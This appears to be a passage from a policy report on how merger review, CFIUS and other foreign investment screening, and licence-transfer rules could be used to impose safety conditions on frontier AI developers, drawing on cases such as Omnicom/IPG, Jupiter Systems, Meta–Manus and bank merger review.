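In 2025 the FTC used a merger settlement to pursue an aim well outside the usual concerns about prices and market share. Omnicom had agreed to buy another advertising conglomerate, the Interpublic Group (IPG), for $13.5 billion. Omnicom and IPG were the third- and fourth-largest companies by revenue in the business of buying advertising space for clients, and their merger would reduce the number of large groups in that business from six to five.

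The FTC allowed the merger on terms that the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out. For ten years, Omnicom may not do any of the following because of political or ideological views:

- steer its clients' advertising towards or away from a publisher
- refuse a client's request to advertise with a publisher
- turn away a client
- use "exclusion lists" of publishers to decide where advertisements go.

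A client may still draw up its own exclusion list and have Omnicom apply it.

The FTC alleged that advertising companies had colluded, through industry associations, to keep advertising off certain websites. It argued that five large groups would find it easier than six to agree on a boycott and punish any group that broke the agreement. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called such coordination "tantamount to an agreement not to compete on quality". He admitted that getting a court to rule this way could take years, whereas the settlement bound Omnicom without a trial.

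The FTC (2025) approved the final order 2–0 in September, with one commissioner recused, and added a compliance monitor. The final order also specified in more detail what counts as a political reason. According to MediaPost's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Omnicom/IPG Merger*, Omnicom may not refuse an advertiser over criteria such as "misinformation" or journalistic standards.

Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, a critique from a consumer advocacy group, disputes most of the FTC's reasoning. It argues that advertisers, not agencies, decide where their ads appear, and that the evidence of collusion came from a Republican congressman's reports and Elon Musk's legal complaints. It also objects that the order ignores more likely effects of the merger, such as changes in fees and rebates. This last objection is the strongest, because if losing one of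 six competitors justified a remedy, it is odd that the remedy covered only political boycotts.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the order effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in April a judge declined to suspend the condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked what harm the company had suffered.

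Omnicom had little reason to fight the condition, because delaying the merger would have cost it much more. A frontier developer might accept a safety condition for the same reason. But an FTC hostile to safety rules could also use the prospect of delay to make a developer leave a shared safety programme.

### When rivals agree on safety

The FTC's next advertising cases show how competition law can threaten such programmes. In April 2026, the FTC (2026) and eight states brought a case against three more of the six groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that the three groups had worked through trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard for the websites where advertisements could appear. According to State AG Report, the case was brought under section 5 of the FTC Act and section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain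 trade.

According to the complaint, as quoted by Columbia Gorge News, the agencies would otherwise have competed to develop "lower cost, higher quality, better targeted" safety tools. The three groups settled, and a federal court approved the orders. The FTC later announced that Havas, the last of the six, had accepted similar terms. Within about a year, a condition first imposed in one merger applied across the industry.

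AI developers could face much the same complaint. If the four largest agreed to test every model for eight weeks before release, they would be setting a common minimum standard and competing less on speed and safety methods. An agreement to delay a dangerous model would be even riskier legally, because it would directly limit what customers could buy.

Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that companies can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

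The advertising cases offer less support for challenging AI safety agreements than they may appear to. The companies settled, so no court decided after a trial that a shared safety standard was illegal. The FTC also stressed the harm to publishers who lost revenue over their political views, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon causes no obvious equivalent harm. Still, Proskauer's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* draws lessons from the settlement for other joint industry initiatives on sensitive subjects, and cautious lawyers will probably apply those lessons to AI.

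Competition law can also help safety by penalizing rivals that agree to limit it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust systems. The carmakers had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. Developers that secretly agreed to test no more than the legal minimum could face a similar case.

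Sharing information about a newly discovered danger, with each company free to decide its response, carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates. American companies have had less official guidance on which collaborations are lawful since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A duty imposed by law avoids most of the problem, because developers can each comply with SB 53 without agreeing with one another on anything.

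### Whether merger conditions work

Merger conditions fall into two groups. A structural condition makes a company sell part of its business, usually to keep a competitor in the market. A conduct condition tells the merged company how to behave. Most safety conditions would be conduct conditions, which have a worse reputation than structural ones.

The FTC's largest review of its own record covered 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012. The FTC (2017) examined 50 of them through detailed case studies, 15 through questionnaires to buyers of the businesses sold, and 24 in the pharmaceutical industry through internal and public data. In the case studies, every sale of an ongoing business maintained or restored competition. Sales of more limited packages of assets succeeded less often, though most did. Conditions on mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain, where agencies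 often use conduct promises, also achieved their aims. However, the FTC was evaluating its own orders, and it measured success by competition in the market rather than by whether companies kept every promise.

John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. His *Merger Remedies* (2016) drew on about 50 studies of completed mergers, with about 120 observations of price changes for individual products. Conditions should prevent a merger from raising prices, so if they work, the average increase should be about zero.

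| Mergers studied | Average price change |
|---|---|
| All mergers | +7.2% |
| With a required sale of assets | +7.1% |
| With conduct conditions | +16.0% |

These averages don't prove that conduct conditions made matters worse, because agencies may choose them for mergers that are hard to fix any other way, and prices might have risen even more without them. The FTC economists Michael Vita and David Osinski published a critical review of Kwoka's work, and Vita (2018) disputed his answers in a later rejoinder. A European study that Kwoka cites used the same method on 27 mergers and found that prices rose by 0.6 percent after mergers with conditions, compared with 5.1 percent after those cleared without any. It did not separate conduct conditions from sales of assets.

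Kwoka's explanation is more useful for AI safety than his averages. A company that sells a factory loses control of it, and the new owner has a strong incentive to compete. A conduct condition leaves the company in control but requires it to act against its own interest, so it will look for ways around the rules. A company that promises to delay a profitable model has the same incentive to evade its commitment.

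An article in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Remedies* (2020) describes a disputed merger condition. In 2010 the Justice Department let the ticket seller Ticketmaster merge with the concert promoter Live Nation. The merged company promised not to withhold concerts from venues that used another ticket seller. The department later said the company had repeatedly broken this promise, but the company argued that the wording only stopped it from withholding all of its concerts, not some of them. In 2020 the department clarified the wording, added a monitor and extended the order, but did not fine the company for its earlier conduct. In 2024 it sued to break up the company.

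The same article describes a promise that Google made when it bought the flight software company ITA in 2011. The promise allowed employees who knew competitors' secrets to move to another part of Google and use whatever they remembered, provided they had not memorized it on purpose. An AI developer's promise to keep dangerous research away from its product teams could easily have a similar loophole.

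Kwoka thinks conduct conditions are more likely to work when products are simple and standardized, the company keeps the relevant units separate, an outside monitor checks compliance, and technology changes slowly. An authority could require separate units and a monitor at a frontier developer, but the products are complicated and change every few months. Conditions that are easy to check, such as publishing test results before release, should work better than a general promise to test responsibly.

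Some economists would rather change who makes the decisions. In the same issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, Zoë Hitzig and three co-authors propose "stakeholder remedies", which would give people subject to a company's market power a part in its governance. OpenAI's agreement with California applied a related idea by leaving a nonprofit committee the power to halt a release. An authority that imposed such a remedy in a merger would not have to predict how future models should be tested, but it would have to find people independent of the company who knew enough to judge its models.

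## Foreign investment screening

Officials who screen foreign investments look for threats to national security, which are closer to AI safety than the harms to competition that merger authorities look for. They can also intervene more in how a company is run than merger authorities usually do. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can limit which employees see a company's technology, require a government-approved director, and remove an investor's voting power. But it can act only when a deal involves a foreign investor.

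### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS has nine member departments and offices, and the Treasury chairs it. Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes three kinds of deals that it can review:

- mergers and purchases that could give a foreign person control of a US business
- certain purchases and leases of land and buildings
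- some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

If an investment doesn't give a foreign investor control, CFIUS can review it only if the investor gets something beyond a financial return, such as a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. CFIUS usually cannot review a foreign fund's purchase of non-voting shares if the fund asks for nothing else.

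Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are certain investments in critical technologies, which the law defines largely through export controls, and certain deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. A review then goes through up to five steps:

1. The parties file either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration, after which it can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open its own review or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion.
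2. CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice.
3. If it needs longer, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If it finds a risk that conditions would resolve, it negotiates or imposes a mitigation agreement and clears the deal.
5. If conditions would not be enough, the parties usually abandon the deal. Otherwise CFIUS can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

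The formal limit for a notice is therefore 120 days. In practice, parties that need more time to negotiate withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the clock. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 51 notices that parties had withdrawn and refiled. Lapses in government funding also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total.

Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor". The government can't normally reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled it or materially broke a mitigation agreement. If the companies never file, the government can review the deal at any time, even years after closing.

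### Two limits on safety conditions

CFIUS has to connect its conditions to a risk that the foreign investment creates. Suppose a Gulf state's fund buys 20 percent of a frontier developer and gets a board seat. CFIUS could bar the fund's staff from seeing the developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. CFIUS would struggle to make the developer test its models for dangerous behaviour, because an untested model is just as dangerous under American ownership. To justify testing, officials would have to argue that the investor made the danger worse, for instance by pressing for faster releases or learning of flaws that its government could exploit.

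The other limit is that CFIUS may use mitigation only after determining that other laws don't give adequate authority to address the risk. It must also determine that the measures will resolve the risk and that officials can verify and enforce compliance. The president must make a similar finding about other laws before blocking a deal, though that finding doesn't have to cover the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

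This makes CFIUS a poor way to enforce a federal safety duty that already exists. If Congress let an agency block unsafe models, as the Senate draft of September 2026 proposed, CFIUS would find it harder to justify a condition covering the same danger. State laws such as SB 53 probably wouldn't create this problem, because they give the federal government no power to act. CFIUS is better suited to creating new duties where Congress has left a gap.

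The factors CFIUS must weigh can also conflict. A deal's effect on critical infrastructure and critical technologies could support strict security at an AI developer, while an official could cite the deal's effect on American technological leadership against any condition that slowed the developer down.

### How often CFIUS attaches conditions

Two figures circulate for 2025, 7 percent and 12 percent, and both are correct. CFIUS received 207 notices of deals within its remit and cleared 15 after reaching mitigation agreements, which is about 7 percent. It adopted some measure or condition for 25 notices, or about 12 percent. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*, an analysis by a law firm, breaks down the larger figure:

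| What CFIUS did in 2025 | Notices |
|---|---|
| Cleared the deal with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Made a mitigation agreement for a deal the parties abandoned | 2 |
| Set conditions, without a full agreement, for a deal the parties abandoned | 5 |
| Imposed temporary measures during its review | 2 |
| Negotiated temporary measures during its review | 1 |
| Total | 25 |

The 7 percent figure is the relevant measure of how often CFIUS approves a deal in exchange for promises, because the other ten notices involved deals that the parties abandoned or protections that applied only during the review. It is slightly too low, because a deal that is withdrawn and refiled counts more than once in the total. *CFIUS at 50*, an analysis by another law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, puts the 15 cases at 9 percent of distinct deals.

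In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals either because CFIUS could find no conditions that would resolve the national security risk or because the parties would not accept the conditions it proposed. They dropped three more for commercial reasons.

CFIUS now clears a smaller share of deals with conditions. According to Dechert, the share was about 14 percent in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2024. In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, in which he told officials to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. Under the policy, agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can complete within a set time. Dechert points out that the decline began before this policy, so the policy can't explain all of it.

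AI safety duties don't fit well with a policy of preferring tasks that can be completed. A developer could build a secure facility for its model weights by a deadline, but it would have to repeat safety testing for every new model. Officials who follow the policy would be more likely to accept a commitment to build the facility than one to keep testing.

The law also requires officials to review CFIUS agreements periodically and to end or amend those that a threat no longer justifies. In 2025 CFIUS ended 23 agreements and conditions and materially changed four, leaving 234 in force, down from 242. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that this small drop may reflect early efforts to carry out the 2025 policy. OpenAI's memorandum with California would be harder to end than a CFIUS agreement.

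### Who enforces conditions inside a company

CFIUS must keep company filings confidential and doesn't publish its mitigation agreements, but its annual report lists the types of conditions it uses. Many control access, for example by separating computer networks or restricting who can see sensitive information. Others place people inside the company to monitor compliance with the agreement, or give the government a say in later decisions.

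| Condition | How it works | Possible use for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Oversees compliance from day to day | Report escaped models and failures of monitoring |
| Security director or board committee | Oversees compliance from the board | Review test results before a release |
| Outside monitor or auditor | Checks records and systems | Confirm that safeguards are running |
| Proxy holder or voting trustee | Takes over the foreign investor's role in governance | Stop the investor from pressing for risky decisions |
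| Government non-objection | Company must ask before certain changes | Ask before moving model weights abroad |

The security officer is probably the most useful of these for AI safety. CFIUS expects these officers to stay in frequent contact with the government, meet officials without anyone else from the company present, and act in what they reasonably believe is the US national security interest. OpenAI's agreement with California created no such role. An officer with a duty to report to the government could have passed on the warning signs that OpenAI's responders dismissed before the Hugging Face attack, if someone had told the officer about them.

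A proxy holder would do much less for safety. This arrangement keeps a foreign owner from influencing the business, but it leaves the American managers in charge. If those managers are taking risks with their models, the proxy holder has little reason to stop them.

### The US Steel golden share

In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase in mid-2025 on condition that the companies sign a security agreement. They also gave the US government a "golden share", which carries no right to profits but lets the government veto certain decisions.

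US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send jobs or production abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants early. Trump or his designee holds this veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it afterwards. In September 2025 US Steel reversed a decision to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected and, according to press reports, invoked its golden share.

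A golden share in an AI developer could require the company to get the government's consent before releasing a model or removing a safety committee, so officials could decide case by case. A veto written into the company's charter is also harder to ignore than a promise to behave responsibly.

However, US Steel's golden share mostly protects jobs and investment, and the government got it in an unusual deal. Kirkland & Ellis warn against treating the deal as a template because it involved a public dispute, lawsuits and a change of president. A president who personally holds a veto could use it for political ends as easily as for safety.

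### TikTok's algorithm

The TikTok case is the closest example of officials trying to supervise complex software through a mitigation agreement. In 2022 TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered CFIUS a draft agreement under which Oracle, an American technology company, would inspect TikTok's source code, and the US government could suspend the service if TikTok broke certain promises. Officials rejected the offer because they doubted that they could verify compliance. They later told a court that the code had about 2 billion lines and that Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years.

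Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX each own 15 percent, while ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. The joint venture is supposed to retrain the video recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle is supposed to secure the algorithm in its American data centres.

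This oversight came from the sale and the 2024 law, not from a CFIUS agreement. *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge* (Foretek, 2026) reported that engineers had gone to a federal appeals court to challenge the government's approval of the sale. The Justice Department argued that they had sued too late and had no standing. If it wins on those grounds, the court will not decide whether the sale met the law's requirements.

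Officials would face a harder problem with a frontier model, because engineers can't readily understand how a trained model works by reading its billions of numbers, as they can with source code. A condition that required the developer to pass specified tests would be easier to verify than one that required officials to understand how the model works.

### Inspections and fines

CFIUS rarely fined anyone for most of its history. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*, it imposed only two civil penalties between 1975 and 2022. It then fined three companies in 2023 and was much tougher in 2024:

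- T-Mobile, the mobile phone company, paid $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and for reporting some of the incidents late. It had signed its agreement when it merged with Sprint.
- Several companies agreed to pay $18 million, some of which CFIUS could waive, because they had not moved sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary.
- A company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left nobody to carry out the board's security duties.
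- A party to a proposed deal paid $1.25 million over a filing that contained forged documents and signatures.

The T-Mobile case is the closest to AI safety because reporting incidents late also violates SB 53. It shows that CFIUS will punish a large company for not telling the government about a problem. But T-Mobile broke its agreement in 2020 and 2021 and didn't pay until 2024, and the $60 million penalty was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue.

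The $8.5 million case shows that shareholders can disable a safeguard that relies on independent directors if they can remove those directors. OpenAI's agreement has the same weakness where its conditions rely on independent directors. In the earlier case, CFIUS could at least fine the company afterwards.

Since December 2024, the maximum fine for breaking a mitigation agreement has been $5 million, the value of the deal, or the value of the violator's stake in the business, whichever is greatest. An investor that put $30 billion into a frontier developer could in theory face a $30 billion fine for one violation, 30,000 times the maximum under SB 53. CFIUS has never imposed a fine close to that size.

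CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025, and its officials made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. During a visit, officials interview executives and employees, inspect records and check physical and digital access controls. Kirkland & Ellis and Pillsbury both attribute the decline in visits mainly to the funding lapses rather than to a change in policy. Whatever the cause, 40 visits could have covered at most about one in six of the 234 agreements in force. An agency that checked frontier developers at this rate could easily miss several generations of models at a single company.

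### The Jupiter Systems lawsuit

Presidents have blocked deals under this law for decades, but the Justice Department first went to court to enforce such an order in February 2026. The case concerns Jupiter Systems, a California company that makes video walls for military command centres and other customers. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without filing with CFIUS.

CFIUS asked Suirui and Jupiter for a notice in 2024. It found that a listed Chinese military company held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. On 8 July 2025 Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. CFIUS extended the deadline twice at the companies' request, finally to 3 February 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The department filed its complaint six days later. Johnson notes in *Unsheathing its Sword* that Suirui had also missed a deadline to submit a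 term sheet showing how it would meet the order.

Suirui argued that CFIUS had violated its right to due process by giving it only summaries of the evidence. It also argued that its ownership could not be an urgent threat because the deal had closed years earlier. On 26 May the judge rejected both arguments for the time being and put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the court. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains that the risk came from what Suirui could do while it controlled Jupiter, so the government did not have to show that Suirui had done anything wrong. Suirui has appealed.

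The case shows how much courts defer to the government on national security. If CFIUS concluded that a foreign owner could steal a developer's models, it could act before any theft occurred, whereas a state prosecuting a developer under SB 53 has to prove a violation. This advantage applies only to risks from the foreign owner, not to those from careless engineers.

The case also shows how slow and destructive a forced sale can be. Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years before the president acted. According to Freshfields, the receiver expected in June that Jupiter's remaining cash would run out by mid-July. The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) reported in August that the dispute was continuing and the company was close to bankruptcy. If the company were a failing AI developer, the receiver would also have to keep its model weights secure while employees left and creditors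 looked for assets to sell.

### Foreign money in frontier developers

Several frontier developers have large foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI by the end of 2025. MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that also owns part of TikTok's American business, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's has invested in Anthropic.

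CFIUS is not publicly known to have imposed conditions on any of these investments. It may have reviewed some of them, but the law requires it to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. Investors from Japan filed 23 notices in 2025 and those from the United Arab Emirates filed 18, but CFIUS doesn't name the companies involved. Many of the investments could fall outside its jurisdiction, because a minority investor without a board seat or access to technical information may not need clearance.

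A better-documented review involved Cerebras, which makes AI chips and is not a frontier developer. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, and the CFIUS review of the purchase delayed Cerebras' plans to go public in 2024. G42 and Cerebras changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

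The Cerebras case shows how much a review can pressure a company and how companies can reduce that pressure. The delay to its listing gave Cerebras a strong reason to satisfy the government. But if CFIUS tried to attach demanding safety conditions to an investment in a frontier developer, the investor could give up its voting rights and keep the financial return. The developer could also turn to American investors, who have plenty of money available.

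### Screening in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. A buyer must get the government's approval before its stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive areas passes 25, 50 or 75 percent. AI is one of these areas. As adopted in 2021, the rules for AI cover companies that work on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cybersecurity. A deal that needs approval but closes without it is legally void.

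Ministers can also call in other deals, including purchases of assets such as intellectual property. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could use the same power if a developer licensed its model weights to someone they didn't trust, even though no company had changed owners.

The UK still requires the risk to national security to come from the deal. A minister could object to a British buyer with very poor security, but could not block a deal only because the developer being bought had always been careless. The act also doesn't cover Google's 2014 purchase of the London company DeepMind, the country's best-known frontier developer, because ministers can't review deals completed before November 2020.

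Individual EU countries decide whether to approve foreign investments, while the European Commission gives opinions. The 2019 regulation let countries choose not to screen investments at all. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revision that requires every country to have a screening system and to cover sensitive areas including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The revision also covers investments by foreign-controlled EU companies.

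The EU test is security or public order, which sounds broader than the American one. A government could argue that a foreign buyer with a history of safety failures would threaten public order by taking over a European developer, but EU courts read the term narrowly and require a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The new rules also exclude purchases by EU investors, however unsafe their models, unless a foreign owner controls the investor.

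### China and the sale of Manus

China used its own investment review to undo an American company's purchase of an AI developer. Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that on 8 January China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

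On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal in a one-line statement (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It gave no detailed reasons. Gordon (2026) noted in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that it was unclear how Meta could unwind a purchase it had already completed. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government had given the companies several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state.

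By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase out Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, some of Manus's former investors bought the company back for $2 billion. *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (Caixin, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology group Tencent became the largest shareholder, while Benchmark, the American firm that had been the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part.

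The Chinese government got its result less than four months after the order, much faster than the American government has managed with Jupiter. But Meta had owned Manus for about four months before the order and may have learned a lot about its technology. The investors could return the shares and the companies could separate their data, but no authority can make engineers forget how a system works. A review meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading therefore has to happen before the deal closes.

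China's action is not evidence that investment screening makes AI safer. The commerce ministry named laws that protect Chinese technology and control where it goes. None of these laws covers whether Manus's agents are safe to use, and the agents are no safer under Tencent than they were under Meta.

### A trigger based on computing power

The United States also restricts some investments that Americans make abroad. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in effect since 2 January 2025, covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It defines some of the AI systems it covers by the number of computing operations that a developer used to train them:

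| Training compute | Effect on an American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | Must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | May not invest |

The rule also covers systems with certain uses, whatever their training compute. For example, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI exclusively for military use, and they must notify the Treasury if the company intends its AI for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. In December 2025, Congress gave the outbound programme a firmer legal basis and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing thresholds apply until new ones replace them.

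The Treasury doesn't normally approve investments one by one under its outbound investment rule, so the rule is not a transaction gate. The investor has to work out whether the rule prohibits the deal. If the rule only requires notice, the investor can file up to 30 days after closing. The rule also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so an American fund that is barred from buying a private stake in a Chinese developer may be able to invest once the developer lists in Hong Kong.

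CFIUS review depends first on who is investing, while the outbound rule also depends on what the company has built. A legislature could adapt this second trigger by requiring approval for any large investment in a developer that has trained a model above a set threshold, wherever the investor comes from. Such a law would cover American investors in American developers, and officials would no longer have to attribute a danger to foreign ownership when it exists regardless of who owns the company. New York's RAISE Act already defines frontier models this way, so a developer would know whether it was covered.

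Compute is only a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, and they can improve a model after its main training run or teach a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A threshold that covers only the leading developers today could miss a dangerous model in two years, or cover dozens of harmless ones. The lower threshold for biological data addresses part of this problem, because it reflects the concern that a modest model trained on genetic sequences could help someone design a pathogen.

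Under the outbound rule, investors must also make a reasonable and diligent inquiry into how much compute a developer used, but the developer may refuse to answer or give a false figure. A domestic version could require developers to report their training compute directly to the government, so that a deal would not depend on an investor's guess.

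## Licences and licence transfers

Some businesses can't operate without a government licence. A bank needs one to take deposits, a television station needs one to broadcast, and a power company needs one to run a reactor. The regulator checks the applicant before granting the licence, but an unsuitable owner could avoid that check by buying a company that is already licensed. Licensing laws therefore usually require the regulator's consent before anyone takes control of a licensed company.

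No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so for now licence-transfer rules apply to AI developers only when they or their parent companies hold licences for other activities. SpaceX, which owns xAI, holds licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its Starlink satellites. Anyone buying control of SpaceX would need the FCC's consent, whatever they planned to do with xAI's models.

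The legal test differs a great deal between sectors:

| Sector | Main test when control changes | If the regulator doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New owner is qualified, and the transfer is lawful | Deal can't close |
| Banking | Competition, finances, management, financial stability, money-laundering controls and the community's needs | Some deals go ahead after a deadline |
| Broadcasting and telecoms | "Public interest, convenience, and necessity" | Deal can't close |

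Banking is a partial exception to the rule that a licence deal can't proceed until the regulator approves it. If the Federal Reserve doesn't act on a bank holding company's proposed purchase within 91 days of receiving the complete record, the law treats the purchase as approved.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act bars anyone from transferring a reactor licence, directly or by selling control of the company that holds it, without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC asks whether the new owner has the technical skill and the money to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. The law also restricts foreign control.

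The NRC doesn't need to write new safety rules when it reviews a transfer, because the licence already contains rules that bind the new owner. It also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, so it can find out how the plant is run without waiting for a sale.

A narrow test can leave objectors unsatisfied. When Entergy sold the closed Indian Point plant to Holtec for dismantling, New York State objected that Holtec might run out of money, but the NRC approved the transfer in November 2020. The state got more through its own utility regulator, whose consent the companies also needed. Holtec agreed to keep at least $400 million in the dismantling fund for ten years.

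### The Community Reinvestment Act

Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977 because many banks took deposits in poorer neighbourhoods but refused to lend there. The act requires banks to help meet the credit needs of their whole community, as far as sound banking allows. Federal examiners review each bank every few years and publish one of four ratings, from "outstanding" to "substantial noncompliance".

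A bad rating carries no fine, but regulators must take the bank's record into account when it applies to merge or to open or move a branch. In 2017, for example, regulators cut Wells Fargo's rating to "needs to improve", which made it harder for the bank to expand.

Bank merger review is the best American model of using an approval to enforce an existing duty. Examiners have already recorded how well a bank has met its duty before anyone proposes a merger, whereas the officials who negotiated with OpenAI had to work out what to ask for during the deal.

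Regulators rarely block a bank merger under the Community Reinvestment Act. The Federal Reserve first did so in 1989, when it stopped a large Chicago bank from buying a small one in Arizona, and well over nine in ten banks receive one of the top two ratings. Most of the pressure on banks comes from the risk of delay. Community groups can slow a merger by objecting to it, so a bank in a hurry may sign an agreement with them that promises a certain amount of lending. When Capital One wanted to buy Discover, it announced a five-year plan worth $265 billion. The act does not require these pledges, regulators generally do not enforce them, and the totals include loans that a bank would have made anyway.

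Raphael Bostic and Breck Robinson (2003) tested whether the agreements affected lending by combining a database of agreements with federal mortgage records from the 1990s and comparing counties over time. Lending to the groups the agreements were meant to help rose where more agreements were in force. However, community groups may have won agreements in places where lending was about to grow anyway, and comparing counties can't fully rule this out.

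Bostic and three other economists (2002) looked instead at banks' lending before mergers. Banks that made a larger share of their mortgages to low- and moderate-income borrowers were more likely to buy another bank in the following year. The economists concluded that banks were preparing for the review, but banks with good records may simply have been more willing to apply.

Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors (2012) used the most precise design, comparing banks facing an examination with other banks lending in the same neighbourhood in the same month. In the six quarters around an examination, lending was about 5 percent higher per quarter, and loans made in that period defaulted about 15 percent more often, which would raise a 4 percent default rate to 4.6 percent. The effects were largest at big banks and during the boom in privately packaged mortgages.

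Carolina Reid and colleagues (2013) disputed this reading. They pointed out that examiners look back over several years of lending, so a last-minute surge would do little for a bank's rating, and they doubted that the riskier loans were the kind that earned credit under the act. They also pointed out that the comparison banks were subject to the act too. The original study therefore measures the effect of an approaching examination, not of the act as a whole, which could be larger or smaller.

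Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura found better evidence about the act as a whole. In 2014 the government redrew the boundaries of the Philadelphia market, and some neighbourhoods no longer counted as lower-income under the act. Banks then made over 10 percent fewer home purchase loans there. Lenders not covered by the act replaced about half of the lost loans, often with more expensive ones.

Together, the studies suggest that the act increases lending modestly and that some banks try harder when they expect an examination. If Agarwal's result is correct, a similar problem could arise in AI. A bank can meet a lending target by accepting weaker borrowers, and a developer judged on the number of tests it runs could run many easy ones before a merger. A published safety rating would also need examiners who can tell easy tests from rigorous ones.

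### The FCC and the public interest

The FCC has the widest discretion of the three regulators. Companies must show that a transfer would serve the public interest, which can cover competition, local news, internet access and much else. If the FCC isn't convinced, it must send the case to a hearing, and companies often abandon the deal rather than wait for the hearing.

In January 2011 the FCC let the cable company Comcast take control of NBCUniversal, which owned a television network and a film studio. Its conditions went far beyond prices. Among other things, Comcast had to:

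- offer cheap internet access to poorer families with children
- sell internet access without a television package at $49.95 a month
- group rival news channels with its own when it arranged channels that way
- add local news on NBC's stations.

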